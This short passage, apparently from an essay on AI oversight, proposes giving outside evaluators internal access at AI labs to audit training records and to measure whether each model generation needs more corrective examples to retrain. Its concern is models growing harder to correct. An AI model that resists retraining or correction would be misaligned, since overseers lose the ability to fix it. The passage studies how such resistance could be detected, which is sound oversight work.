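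Outside evaluators could provide a more independent check. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and monika_j and Hobbhahn describe a first pilot towards such an arrangement at OpenAI. With access to training records, evaluators could find out which rewards came from models and which standards people set. With access to the models, they could also run the missing experiment, measuring whether each generation takes more corrective examples to retrain than the last.
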